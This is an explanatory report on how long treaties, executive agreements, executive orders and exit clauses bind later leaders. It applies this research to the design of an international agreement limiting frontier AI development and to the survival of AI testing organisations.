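The US Constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one, and presidents have ended some on their own. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end treaties. George W. Bush later withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Donald Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty, both without asking the Senate.

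In December 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and denies money for a withdrawal. No court has ruled on the law. In 2020 the Justice Department argued that a milder statute, which required the president to notify Congress before leaving the Open Skies Treaty, was unconstitutional. Even so, a president trying to leave NATO would now face a lawsuit and a fight over funds, which no president faced over the Paris agreement.

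### Do treaties last longer?

Scholars disagree about whether a treaty is the most durable form of agreement. Oona Hathaway, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2008 that treaties are less reliable than congressional-executive agreements, because a president can leave a treaty more easily and because many treaties have no effect in US courts until Congress passes a separate law. Lisa Martin, a political scientist, argued that treaties are more reliable, because a president who goes to the trouble of winning two thirds of the Senate probably means to keep the promise.

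Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared how long treaties and executive agreements stay in force. The data cover 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, about 5% of them treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, a list the State Department publishes every year. A companion guide records which agreements have disappeared since the previous year's list. Treaties were easy to tell from executive agreements because only treaties have a Senate document number.

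The dates can be slightly wrong. For example, the START I arms control treaty expired in December 2009 but was still on the 2010 list. The list also leaves out secret agreements and does not distinguish sole executive agreements from congressional-executive agreements.

Treaties might last longer only because presidents use them for subjects in which agreements last a long time anyway. In Nyarko's data, 94% of extradition agreements were treaties but only 1% of defence agreements were. The analysis therefore controlled for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed, and the president's strength in the Senate. It used a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis, which has the form

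h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk that an agreement of age t will end, each x is a characteristic such as being a treaty, and each b measures how much that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. The model needs no assumption about how the baseline risk changes with age. Nyarko repeated the analysis with a model designed for yearly data, and the results agreed.

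A typical executive agreement from 1982 had a 50% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 15% for a comparable treaty. If the risk was the same every year, about 2.3% of the remaining executive agreements and 0.5% of the remaining treaties would end each year. After eight years, 83 of every 100 executive agreements and 96 of every 100 treaties would be left.

Nyarko built the "typical" agreement in this calculation from the most common value of each characteristic, which makes it a defence agreement with Mexico from the Reagan years. The gap between the two legal forms is therefore more informative than either percentage. Across the whole dataset, about 20% of agreements ended over 129,518 agreement-years, a crude loss rate of 1.2% a year.

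Agreements of both legal forms usually survived changes of president. An agreement signed in 1982 and still in force in 2012 had lasted through four such changes, three of them between parties. Most of these agreements dealt with subjects like postal services, aviation or scientific cooperation, which few presidents have reason to disturb. A contested limit on AI development would get much more attention from a new president.

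Nyarko favors Martin's explanation. Getting two thirds of the Senate to consent takes time and concessions, so a president who expects to drop the promise will choose an easier form of agreement. Foreign governments can then read the choice of a treaty as a sign of serious intent. If this is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president is weak in the Senate, because a treaty is then harder to obtain.

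To check, Nyarko scored the president's strength in the Senate by multiplying each party's seats by how often its members vote together, then subtracting the opposition's result from that of the president's party. Suppose the president's party has 52 seats and votes together 80% of the time, while the opposition has 48 seats and votes together 90% of the time. The score is 41.6 − 43.2, or −1.6, so the president is slightly weak even though their party has a majority.

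A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 73% lower than an executive agreement's when the score was below zero, and about 69% lower when it was above zero. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. For most of the agreements, the president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats at the time. It never held the 67 needed to approve a treaty alone, so every treaty in the period needed votes from both parties. Nyarko also suggests a simpler possibility, that governments may take treaties more seriously only because other governments do, just as children treat a "pinky swear" as more serious than an ordinary promise.

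### Planned endings and forced choices

Koremenos (2019) objects in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko's analysis leaves out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Many international agreements set an end date. The United States and Taiwan signed four successive agreements on food exports between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities as harvests and prices changed. In a dataset like Nyarko's, such a series would look like several failures, although the cooperation never stopped.

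A short term can also make a promise more credible. In the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, exporting countries accepted quotas that raised and steadied the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas were temporary. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreements required more of the United States than the racial discrimination convention, which has no end date and remains on the State Department's list.

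Koremenos supports the argument with 76 US agreements from a random sample of 234 in the United Nations' treaty collection. The executive agreements were much more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term. The sample is small, and Koremenos did not reanalyse Nyarko's data, so the share of the gap that planned expiry explains is unknown. It is probably large, but for planned expiry to explain the whole gap, more than three quarters of the executive agreements' endings would have to be planned expiries or replacements, and none of the treaties' endings could be.

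Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, questions whether an agreement's age measures its strength at all. The State Department's list does not show whether an agreement ended because the United States withdrew, the other side withdrew, or both agreed to end it. An agreement can also stay on the list for years while a party is violating it or after everybody has forgotten it. Nyarko therefore measured what this report calls survival in text.

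Swaine also doubts that presidents choose treaties as a signal. In two of the best-known cases, the SALT II arms treaty of 1979 and the nuclear reductions treaty that George W. Bush signed with Russia in 2002, senators had insisted on the treaty form, so its use is weak evidence of the president's intentions.

Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, notes that executive agreements Congress approved after the negotiation may last about as long as treaties, while those resting on an earlier statute tend to end sooner. Both sides of the debate would expect this, Martin because a new vote in Congress is hard to win, and Koremenos because presidents can easily replace an agreement under an old statute without asking Congress again.

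Nyarko found that US treaties stay in force longer than executive agreements, but this is weak evidence that the treaty form causes the difference. An agreement that can win 67 senators already has support in both parties, and that support would probably protect it under a new president whatever its legal form. For someone designing an AI agreement, the Senate vote may therefore be more useful for testing how much support exists than for binding the next president. Treaties constrain later presidents only weakly, as the US withdrawals from the INF and Anti-Ballistic Missile treaties show.

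### The move to nonbinding agreements

Nyarko's data contain no nonbinding agreements, because the State Department's list covers only binding ones. Yet many of recent presidents' most important agreements have been nonbinding. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) reports that Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in his first three and a half years, and Joe Biden had sent three by the end of 2022. Executive agreements also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 62 in 2022.

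Nobody had collected the nonbinding agreements that were replacing binding ones until Bradley and colleagues gathered more than 3,000 from public sources and freedom-of-information requests to 23 agencies. They divided them into joint statements, which leaders usually issue after a meeting, and more formal documents that often resemble treaties, with articles and termination provisions. The wording of an agreement is a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Of the joint statements, 84% used the word "will" and 46% used "agreement", although the State Department advises against both words in nonbinding texts.

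Nonbinding agreements appeal to presidents mainly because a president can make one on almost any subject without Congress. Until September 2023, presidents did not have to report such agreements. The reporting law that took effect that month covers only some of them and exempts those that the Defense Department and intelligence agencies make under their own authority, so an agreement on military AI could remain unpublished.

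Officials gave Bradley and colleagues other reasons for using nonbinding texts. An Environmental Protection Agency official preferred them because Congress might cut the money needed to carry out an agreement. An antitrust official at the Justice Department described them as a way to build trust with newer partners, such as China and India, before a binding agreement. In some countries an agency can sign only nonbinding texts, and a binding one may take years.

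A nonbinding agreement is somewhat less credible than a binding one, because leaders usually expect leaving it to damage their reputation less. Vladimir Putin insisted on a binding text for the 2002 nuclear reductions treaty partly to hold the United States to it.

Some nonbinding agreements have nevertheless lasted well. The Shanghai Communiqué, which Richard Nixon and China's leaders issued in 1972, prepared the way for normal relations under Carter. The 1975 Helsinki Accords, a set of promises between the Soviet and Western blocs, grew into a permanent security organisation.

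A nonbinding agreement can also constrain a successor from another political party if the other side can retaliate. In February 2020 the Trump administration agreed with the Taliban to withdraw US forces from Afghanistan by May 2021. Biden moved the deadline to August 31 but kept the promise to withdraw. According to Bradley and colleagues, Biden explained that the Taliban would probably have attacked US troops if he had missed the new date.

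### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Nobody signed the agreement, and the State Department described it as only a political commitment. The Obama administration chose this form because it could not get a treaty approved. Secretary of State John Kerry told a congressional committee that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

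Majorities in both houses opposed the Iran nuclear deal but could not stop it under a review law that Congress had passed in 2015. Forty-seven Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could cancel it with the stroke of a pen.

Obama carried out the American side of the Iran nuclear deal by using the power Congress had given presidents to waive sanctions. The waivers expired every few months, so his successor had to keep signing them. Trump did so at first, although he had campaigned against the deal. In May 2018 he withdrew the United States and restored the sanctions. The American commitment had lasted less than three years, including about 16 months under Trump.

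The other parties stayed in the Iran nuclear deal after the United States left, but it soon stopped working. Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year, began to exceed them in 2019, and later went far beyond them. Biden supported the deal but failed to revive it, because Iran's programme had advanced and its government wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which no president could give.

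The UN Security Council's binding resolution on the Iran nuclear deal lasted longer. It incorporated the deal and included a procedure for restoring UN sanctions. When the Trump administration tried to use the procedure in 2020, most Council members refused, arguing that the United States had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it successfully in September 2025.

Making the 2015 Iran nuclear deal a treaty would have done little to keep the United States in it, since Trump left two Senate-approved arms control treaties in the same term. The deeper problem was weak support in Congress, which ruled out a treaty in 2015 and meant that Trump faced few political consequences at home for leaving. The nonbinding form did make the exit quicker, because he had no notice period to wait out and only had to stop signing sanctions waivers.

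### How long executive orders last

An executive order is even easier to undo. A president can revoke or amend an earlier order by issuing a new one, as Thrower points out on the law blog Notice & Comment. But presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021.

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, used survival analysis on executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013 to explain why some last longer than others. In her account, an order's lifespan depends partly on its fixed features and partly on changing political conditions. Orders are more vulnerable when a president with opposing views takes office. They are also more vulnerable if the signer's party controlled Congress when the order was signed, because the signer had less need to compromise.

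With the data extended to 2021, an executive order has about an 11% chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term, or roughly 3% a year. The chance is about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president comes from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party controlled Congress.

These averages mix routine orders with controversial ones. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, nearly a quarter of all the revocations in Thrower's data, and the White House called them obsolete or inactive. Counting them as policy reversals would exaggerate how often successors undo each other's work. But many orders that nobody has revoked are also obsolete or inactive, so the survival rate on paper overstates how many orders still have any effect.

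Presidents reverse politically visible orders much more often. Since 1993, every president who took over from the other party has reversed the rule on whether foreign groups that receive US aid may provide or promote abortion. They did so by memorandum, so the counts of executive orders don't include these reversals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, no law dictates when a president must use an executive order, so presidents can often choose which instrument to use.

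Some orders have effects that a successor cannot reverse. In 2015 Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, from local police forces. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the Defense Department had already destroyed much of the equipment. Orders that sell, move or reassign government property or staff are less likely to be revoked than others (21% compared with 30%), probably because revoking them achieves less.

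Orders can also build their own support. *Persistent Unilateral Action* models how a sympathetic president's action can strengthen a weak interest group, which then makes the policy harder for later presidents to reverse.

### Biden's AI order and what outlived it

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks and required companies training the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The change of party fits Thrower's account, but Republicans controlled the House when Biden signed the order, which should have made it somewhat less likely to be revoked.

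Revoking Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did not cancel what agencies had already done under it. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. An action's survival then depended largely on whether it had legal or political support of its own.

A final agency rule is the hardest to remove, because an agency normally has to publish a proposed repeal, invite comments and give reasons that a court will accept. Biden's order had told the Department of Homeland Security to continue modernising the rules for H-1B visas, partly to attract AI experts. The new rules took effect on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump revoked the order. They rested on immigration law, so they stayed in force.

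A contract still binds the government after the policy behind it changes. The government can usually cancel for its own convenience, but it must then pay for the work already done. Existing partnerships can survive for similar reasons. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the National Science Foundation started a pilot programme to give researchers computing power, with equipment and services from technology companies. The pilot continued under Trump, helped by the fact that its plan came from a law. Congress had passed that law over his veto at the end of his first term, as part of a defence bill.

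The guidance for government staff survived with changes. In March 2024 the White House budget office had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, list their uses of AI, and apply minimum safeguards to uses that affected people's rights or safety. Trump's second order gave the office 60 days to revise this guidance. The April 2025 replacement kept the officers and the lists and still required testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses, but dropped much of the material on fairness. Laws passed in 2020 and 2022 already required the office to issue guidance and agencies to list their AI systems, and Trump had ordered such lists in 2020. The US AI Safety Institute also survived the revocation, with a new name and a changed mission.

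The reporting duty for AI companies in Biden's 2023 executive order did not last. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump took office, so the duty still depended on the order. It was the order's most demanding requirement for the leading AI companies, and no statute required a later president to replace it.

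## Exit clauses, notice periods and expiry dates

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, but most international agreements require a government to wait before its withdrawal takes effect. The length of that wait, and whether the agreement lapses or continues if nobody acts, can determine whether a commitment still exists when the next leader takes office.

### What an exit clause contains

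An exit clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave an agreement. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found exit clauses in 70% of a random sample of international agreements. Escape clauses, which let a party suspend a duty for a time without leaving, appeared in 19%, and some agreements had both. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had neither clause and no end date.

Most exit clauses set a notice period between a party's formal announcement and its exit, during which its duties continue. Some add a waiting period, a number of years at the start when no party may give notice. A few duties continue after the exit. For example, a state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, must keep protecting existing investments for another 20 years (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*).

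Clauses may also limit the grounds for leaving. Arms control treaties typically let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The state must give a reason, but the clause doesn't require that reason to be sound. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter because it keeps a state at war bound until the conflict ends, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

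Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a government cancel its notice at any time before the exit takes effect. In November 2016 Yahya Jammeh's government in the Gambia gave the required one year's notice that it would leave the International Criminal Court. Jammeh lost an election the next month, and his successor, Adama Barrow, cancelled the notice in February 2017, so the Gambia never left. Biden likewise cancelled the American notice to leave the World Health Organization before it took effect. A notice period can therefore protect a commitment from an outgoing leader as well as from a new one.

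Omitting an exit clause does not reliably make an agreement permanent. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must then give twelve months' notice. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, calls this wording an uneasy compromise. One of its drafters, Humphrey Waldock, had proposed letting states leave alliances but keeping disarmament treaties in force indefinitely. A treaty limiting AI development looks more like a disarmament treaty, but a government that wanted to leave could dispute the comparison. If it announced its withdrawal without a right to leave, it would remain a party and might be in breach.

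### What each kind of duration asks of a new leader

A new leader can let a fixed-term agreement lapse by doing nothing, but has to end an open-ended one publicly and accept the blame. Koremenos (2016) reports in *The Continent of International Law* that the typical agreement has a fixed term, as do more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones.

An agreement with automatic renewal has a fixed term but continues if nobody acts. Huikuri and Shim coded the exit rules of 2,536 treaties that protect foreign investment. Under the strictest rules, a state can leave only by giving notice within a set window; otherwise the treaty renews. A new government that takes office just after the window closes must wait for the next one.

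Regular review conferences leave an agreement in force and give a new leader a chance to ask for changes without threatening to leave. Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons hold one every five years. If a conference ends without consensus, as several have, the treaty continues unchanged.

The NPT also began with a fixed term. It entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide whether to extend it for a further period or indefinitely. In 1995 the parties chose to extend it indefinitely. By then they had seen the treaty operate for 25 years, and few of their leaders had been in office when it began.

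### The two American exits from the Paris agreement

Under the Paris climate agreement, a party must wait three years before it can give notice to leave, and the exit takes effect a year after notice. The agreement entered into force on November 4, 2016, four days before Donald Trump won his first election. He announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but his government could not give formal notice until November 4, 2019. It did so that day, and the exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 107 days after it had left.

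If the Paris Agreement had required only one year's notice, the United States could have left in June 2018 and stayed out for more than two and a half years before Biden took office. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the withdrawal's real impact. That is fair for American membership but less so for American conduct, since Trump said in June 2017 that the country would immediately stop carrying out its pledges. The clause kept the commitment on paper and made it easy for the next president to revive.

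Trump also had a faster way out. A state that leaves the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris agreement, automatically leaves that agreement too (Helfer, 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). The convention's waiting period had ended long before 2017, so one year's notice would have been enough. The first Trump administration did not use this route, but in January 2026 the second ordered the United States to leave 66 bodies, including the convention.

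The second US exit from the Paris Agreement had no comparable delay. Trump ordered it on January 20, 2025, and the United Nations received the notice a week later. The three-year bar had run out, even counting from the American return in 2021, so the exit took effect on January 27, 2026, with almost three years left in his term. A waiting period protects an agreement from a hostile successor only if that successor takes office before the period ends.

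The Paris Agreement has survived the US withdrawals. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that no other state has withdrawn, but that only 57 of 194 parties had submitted their new climate plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

### Three nuclear treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, the INF Treaty banned a class of missiles, and New START capped deployed long-range nuclear weapons. In all three, Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their own weapons, so they are closer than the Paris Agreement to an AI agreement between rivals. None of them made a party wait before it could give notice of withdrawal.

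| Treaty | US signer | Duration | Notice | Later US administrations that kept it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Nixon, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | Five, from Ford to Clinton | George W. Bush withdrew, effective 2002 |
| INF | Reagan, 1987 | Unlimited | 6 months | Four, from George H. W. Bush to Obama | Trump withdrew, effective 2019 |
| New START | Obama, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Two, Trump's first and Biden's | Expired February 2026, in Trump's second term |

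The two treaties of unlimited duration each lasted about three decades and outlived the Soviet Union. Bush argued that the ABM Treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the strategic situation had changed since the Cold War. His reasons concerned other countries more than any Russian breach, so part of the problem was that the treaty had only two parties.

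The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, but when the Trump administration gave notice in February 2019, it also suspended US obligations, and Russia suspended its own in response. The treaty therefore limited neither side during its last six months.

New START nearly expired on February 5, 2021, when its ten-year term was due to end. The first Trump administration had not agreed an extension with Moscow, which left Biden 16 days after his inauguration to arrange one. He and Vladimir Putin agreed to the full five years with two days left. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. The treaty allowed no further extension, and the two governments did not make a new agreement to keep its limits. The limits therefore lapsed in 2026 without either government having to withdraw or claim that extraordinary events had occurred.

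Counting each treaty separately, new US administrations inherited one of these treaties 14 times, and in three of those cases the treaty ended under that administration. That rate of about one in five is too high to generalize, since all three treaties are on the list partly because they ended. The Biological Weapons Convention is also of unlimited duration and requires only three months' notice to withdraw, but no state has withdrawn since it entered into force in 1975.

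North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how little a notice period can do if a government ignores it. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before the three months ran out. In 2003 it said it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many parties to the treaty still do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### How long notice periods are

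In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined how exit clauses vary across 86 international agreements. Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of these agreements, so roughly 24 require about four months or less and about 62 require more. New START's three-month notice period was short by this standard, while the ABM and INF treaties required six months.

According to Helfer's 2019 lecture, Koremenos found longer notice periods in treaties that address an enforcement problem, where each party would gain by cheating while the others comply. Longer waiting periods are more common in treaties that address a commitment problem, where a government's future preferences may differ from its present ones. Notice gives the other parties time to react, while a waiting period binds a leader's successor for a minimum time.

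The commitment problem is close to the problem of succession. *The Continent of International Law*, an earlier working paper from the same project (Koremenos 2009), gives the example of a 1973 investment treaty between France and Mauritius. Mauritius had a turbulent history and wanted to attract foreign investors by binding itself in case its regime changed. Coders found a commitment problem behind 32% of the economic agreements in the sample but none of the 25 security agreements. If that small sample is representative, few negotiators of security treaties have designed them mainly to bind their own successors. An AI agreement would have both problems, which is a reason to give it a waiting period as well as a notice period.

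A government that wants to bind a treaty partner has to accept the same terms itself. Huikuri and Shim found that investment treaties between democratic home countries and less democratic host countries had longer commitment periods. When the host was also a democracy, the investors' governments accepted easier exits, which left them more freedom. The United States would face the same choice in an AI agreement with China, because a clause strict enough to bind a future Chinese leader would also bind the next American president.

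### Two designs for an AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit the largest AI training runs and much research that makes AI more capable. The agreement would have no expiry date, but a state could leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

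During those twelve months, the leaving state must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A departing United States would therefore have to give up practically all of its AI data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they found in past treaties. They also mention hardware-based controls that would let other states disable a leaving state's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

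Leaving would not free a state from the ban. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other parties could still take what the draft calls protective actions, including sabotage and military strikes. A president who withdrew from the agreement because the ban seemed mistaken would have little reason to carry out the twelve-month duties, so the clause would depend on the threat of force or sanctions.

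Finke considers a looser agreement, in which the NATO states and China would cap the computing power used to train a model. None of the eight sets of treaties in Finke's survey specified when its purpose would be achieved and the restrictions could end. They mainly set rules for states leaving before then. Finke recommends a first period of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties had not agreed on those conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Any party could leave over extraordinary events with four months' notice.

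The four months are based on how fast a rival could build a data centre. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap, and thinks members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt centre would take twelve. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause.

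The two notice periods differ because twelve months gives the remaining members time to respond to the departing state, while four months lets the departing state respond to an outsider. Under Finke's clause, China would have only four months to prepare for an American exit. To build even one new data centre in that time, it would need to match the record for construction time.

Neither notice period would last through a hostile four-year presidency. The table assumes that the president gives notice on inauguration day.

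| Exit rule | Months until exit | Months of the term left |
|---|---|---|
| New START (3 months' notice) | 3 | 45 |
| Finke's proposal (4 months) | 4 | 44 |
| ABM and INF treaties (6 months) | 6 | 42 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft (12 months) | 12 | 36 |
| Paris, as Trump found it in January 2017 | about 45.5 | about 2.5 |

An AI agreement would constrain a new president as strongly as the Paris Agreement did in 2017 only if it had a waiting period of about three years and entered into force shortly before the president took office. If an agreement with the same clause entered into force in January 2027, a president inaugurated in January 2029 could give notice in January 2030 and leave in January 2031, with two years of the term remaining.

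Under Finke's five-year expiry, the agreement ends unless the parties agree to continue it. If a president signs in the first three years of a term, the five years end during the next term. If the president signs in the fourth year, they end in the term after that. The decision falls to a successor unless the signer is re-elected, and a successor could end the agreement by refusing to negotiate. Scher and colleagues' draft has no expiry date. Its review conferences fall every three years, so every four-year term would include at least one, but the agreement would continue whatever happened there.

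Changing the Scher draft would be harder than withdrawing from it. Amendments would need the consensus of its Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could veto the other's proposals. A technical body could change definitions and thresholds more easily, subject to the same veto. A new US president who wanted only a modest relaxation, and could not persuade China, would have to choose between keeping the existing rules and withdrawing.

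### How tightly to bind successors

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that no generation had the right to bind the next, and that laws and constitutions should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would leave periods with no settled government, and that earlier generations pass on benefits as well as burdens. A successor who inherits an AI treaty could make Jefferson's argument, especially if voters elected that leader to end it. But one government's decision to abandon a safety limit could also bind everyone who comes later, if the result were irreversible.

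Governments may refuse to sign agreements with tight exit terms. Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) treats an exit clause as insurance that lets governments accept deeper commitments. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) builds on this idea, adding that long notice periods should encourage states to join because they protect members from sudden departures by others.

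An example with invented numbers shows how much the terms can matter. A government gains 2 points in each year that an agreement suits it. Each year there is a 10% chance that circumstances turn against it permanently, after which it loses 4 points for every year it stays in the agreement. Over ten years it can expect 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.9 good years, worth 11.7 points. The chance that circumstances turn against it during those ten years is 65%.

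| Terms | Expected result if a bad year costs 4 | Expected result if a bad year costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No exit for ten years | −4.8 | −153.8 |
| Twelve months' notice | 9.1 | −14.3 |
| Four months' notice | 10.9 | 3.0 |

If the government loses 4 points in a bad year, it would refuse an agreement with no exit but accept one with either notice period. Cutting notice from twelve months to four would gain it less than 2 points, which is small compared with the eight months of warning its partners would lose. If it loses 40 points in a bad year, perhaps because an outsider is about to overtake it in a decisive technology, it would join only with the shorter notice. The choice between Finke's four months and the draft's twelve therefore depends partly on how much a member expects to lose if an outsider overtakes it while it is still bound.

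A five-year term with no exit would also give the government a positive result in the milder case, about 2.1 points, so an expiry date can partly substitute for an exit clause.

Koremenos argues that flexibility keeps agreements stable. In her account, governments choose details such as notice periods carefully, to allow adjustment while preventing opportunistic exits. A government with a lawful way out also has less reason to cheat in secret. Finke similarly argues that signatories are more likely to violate an AI agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. An announced exit gives the other signatories months to respond, which a hidden training programme would not.

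The argument that flexible terms make agreements last longer is stronger than the evidence for it. Koremenos shows that flexible terms are common and that their design follows the problems governments face, but does not show that agreements with these terms last longer. Governments may also choose flexible terms for subjects where they expect to keep cooperating anyway. Huikuri and Shim make the more limited claim that an exit clause affects when a government leaves once it has decided to, but not necessarily whether it decides to. The Paris exits fit this claim well.

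*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, which covers withdrawals from 1815 to 2014, found that losing one member generally does not end an international organisation. A leading power's exit may even lead the remaining members to reform it. An AI agreement that depends on the United States and China would be much more vulnerable, because the remaining members could not replace either country's restraint.

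Governments could begin with loose terms and tighten them later. Timothy Meyer's *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* observes that weak agreements often become more constraining over time. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, imposed no binding cuts, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that approach and would put the cap in force from the first day, using the five years to settle only the conditions for lifting it. Successors would then inherit a cap already in force while negotiations continued over when to end it.

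## Organisations, inspections and software that keep a commitment running

Most AI commitments have no exit clause or notice period, so their wording does not delay a successor who wants to abandon them. But some have produced an organisation with money, staff and regular business, and a new leader has to decide what to do with it. Political scientists call the process that creates such organisations institutionalisation.

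### How a promise becomes an organisation

A prime minister might promise in a speech that the government will test the most powerful AI models before companies release them. A successor could drop that promise, even the next day, by never mentioning it again.

Once a finance ministry gives a department money for AI testing, the money tends to continue unless somebody proposes a cut and defends it, because officials usually base next year's budget on this year's. The department also hires testers, who would lose their jobs if testing ended and can tell a new minister or a journalist what would stop.

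Testing becomes routine as companies send in models some weeks before release and plan their launches around the results. The testers also build up data that become more useful every year. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, found that recent open models, which anybody can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Only an organisation that had kept testing could make that comparison, and a government that stopped could not easily collect the missing data later.

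Finally, people outside the organisation come to depend on its work. Security agencies read its reports, companies cite its independent checks, and foreign governments without their own testers ask it for help. A new leader can dismiss or reassign staff but not these outside users, so their support is probably the hardest to remove.

All of this protects the organisation more directly than it protects the commitment, so the organisation may survive a change of leaders even if the commitment that created it does not. Testers who keep their salaries may accept an order to test something else, and a budget can continue under a new purpose.

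### How often organisations end

*Death of international organizations*, a census by the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, covers 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 (39%) no longer existed; the share was 34% in an older dataset. Some ended when their members formally dissolved them, others when their founding treaties expired or wars between members destroyed them.

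Governments founded most of these organisations after 1945. If the typical one had about 40 years in which it could have ended, the loss of 39% of them works out to about 1.2% a year. If it had only 25 years, the rate is about 2%. The 1.2% rate matches the crude rate for US international agreements in Nyarko's data.

Researchers disagree about what protects an organisation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that organisations with many and varied members were more likely to survive. Her later study, *What Kills International Organizations?*, combined statistics for 1815 to 2016 with historical cases and identified outside shocks as a leading cause of death. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) ran a survival analysis of 150 organisations between 1815 and 2014 and found that only the size of the secretariat, the permanent staff, was significantly associated with death. Organisations with large staffs coped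 better with pressure. Global conditions and member states' domestic politics did not explain which organisations failed.

Debre and Dijkstra also found that members were more likely to replace an organisation when their preferences diverged or when it was weakly institutionalised. This result and the finding that varied membership helps seem to conflict, but they could both hold if members who disagree can found a new organisation even when they cannot agree to close the old one. The samples also differ greatly in size, and members can be varied without being in conflict.

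Reverse causation may partly explain the result on staff size, because governments give more staff to organisations they already value. The result is still consistent with Gray's finding that autonomous secretariats in attractive cities did better. Debre and Dijkstra found no effect from flexible treaty terms, which weakens the argument in the previous section that flexibility makes cooperation last.

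Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major international organisations that had ended and found that in 21 cases legal arrangements or assets passed to another body. The International Refugee Organization, for instance, shaped the design of the UN refugee agency that followed it. An AI declaration with no staff, archive or property would have little to pass on.

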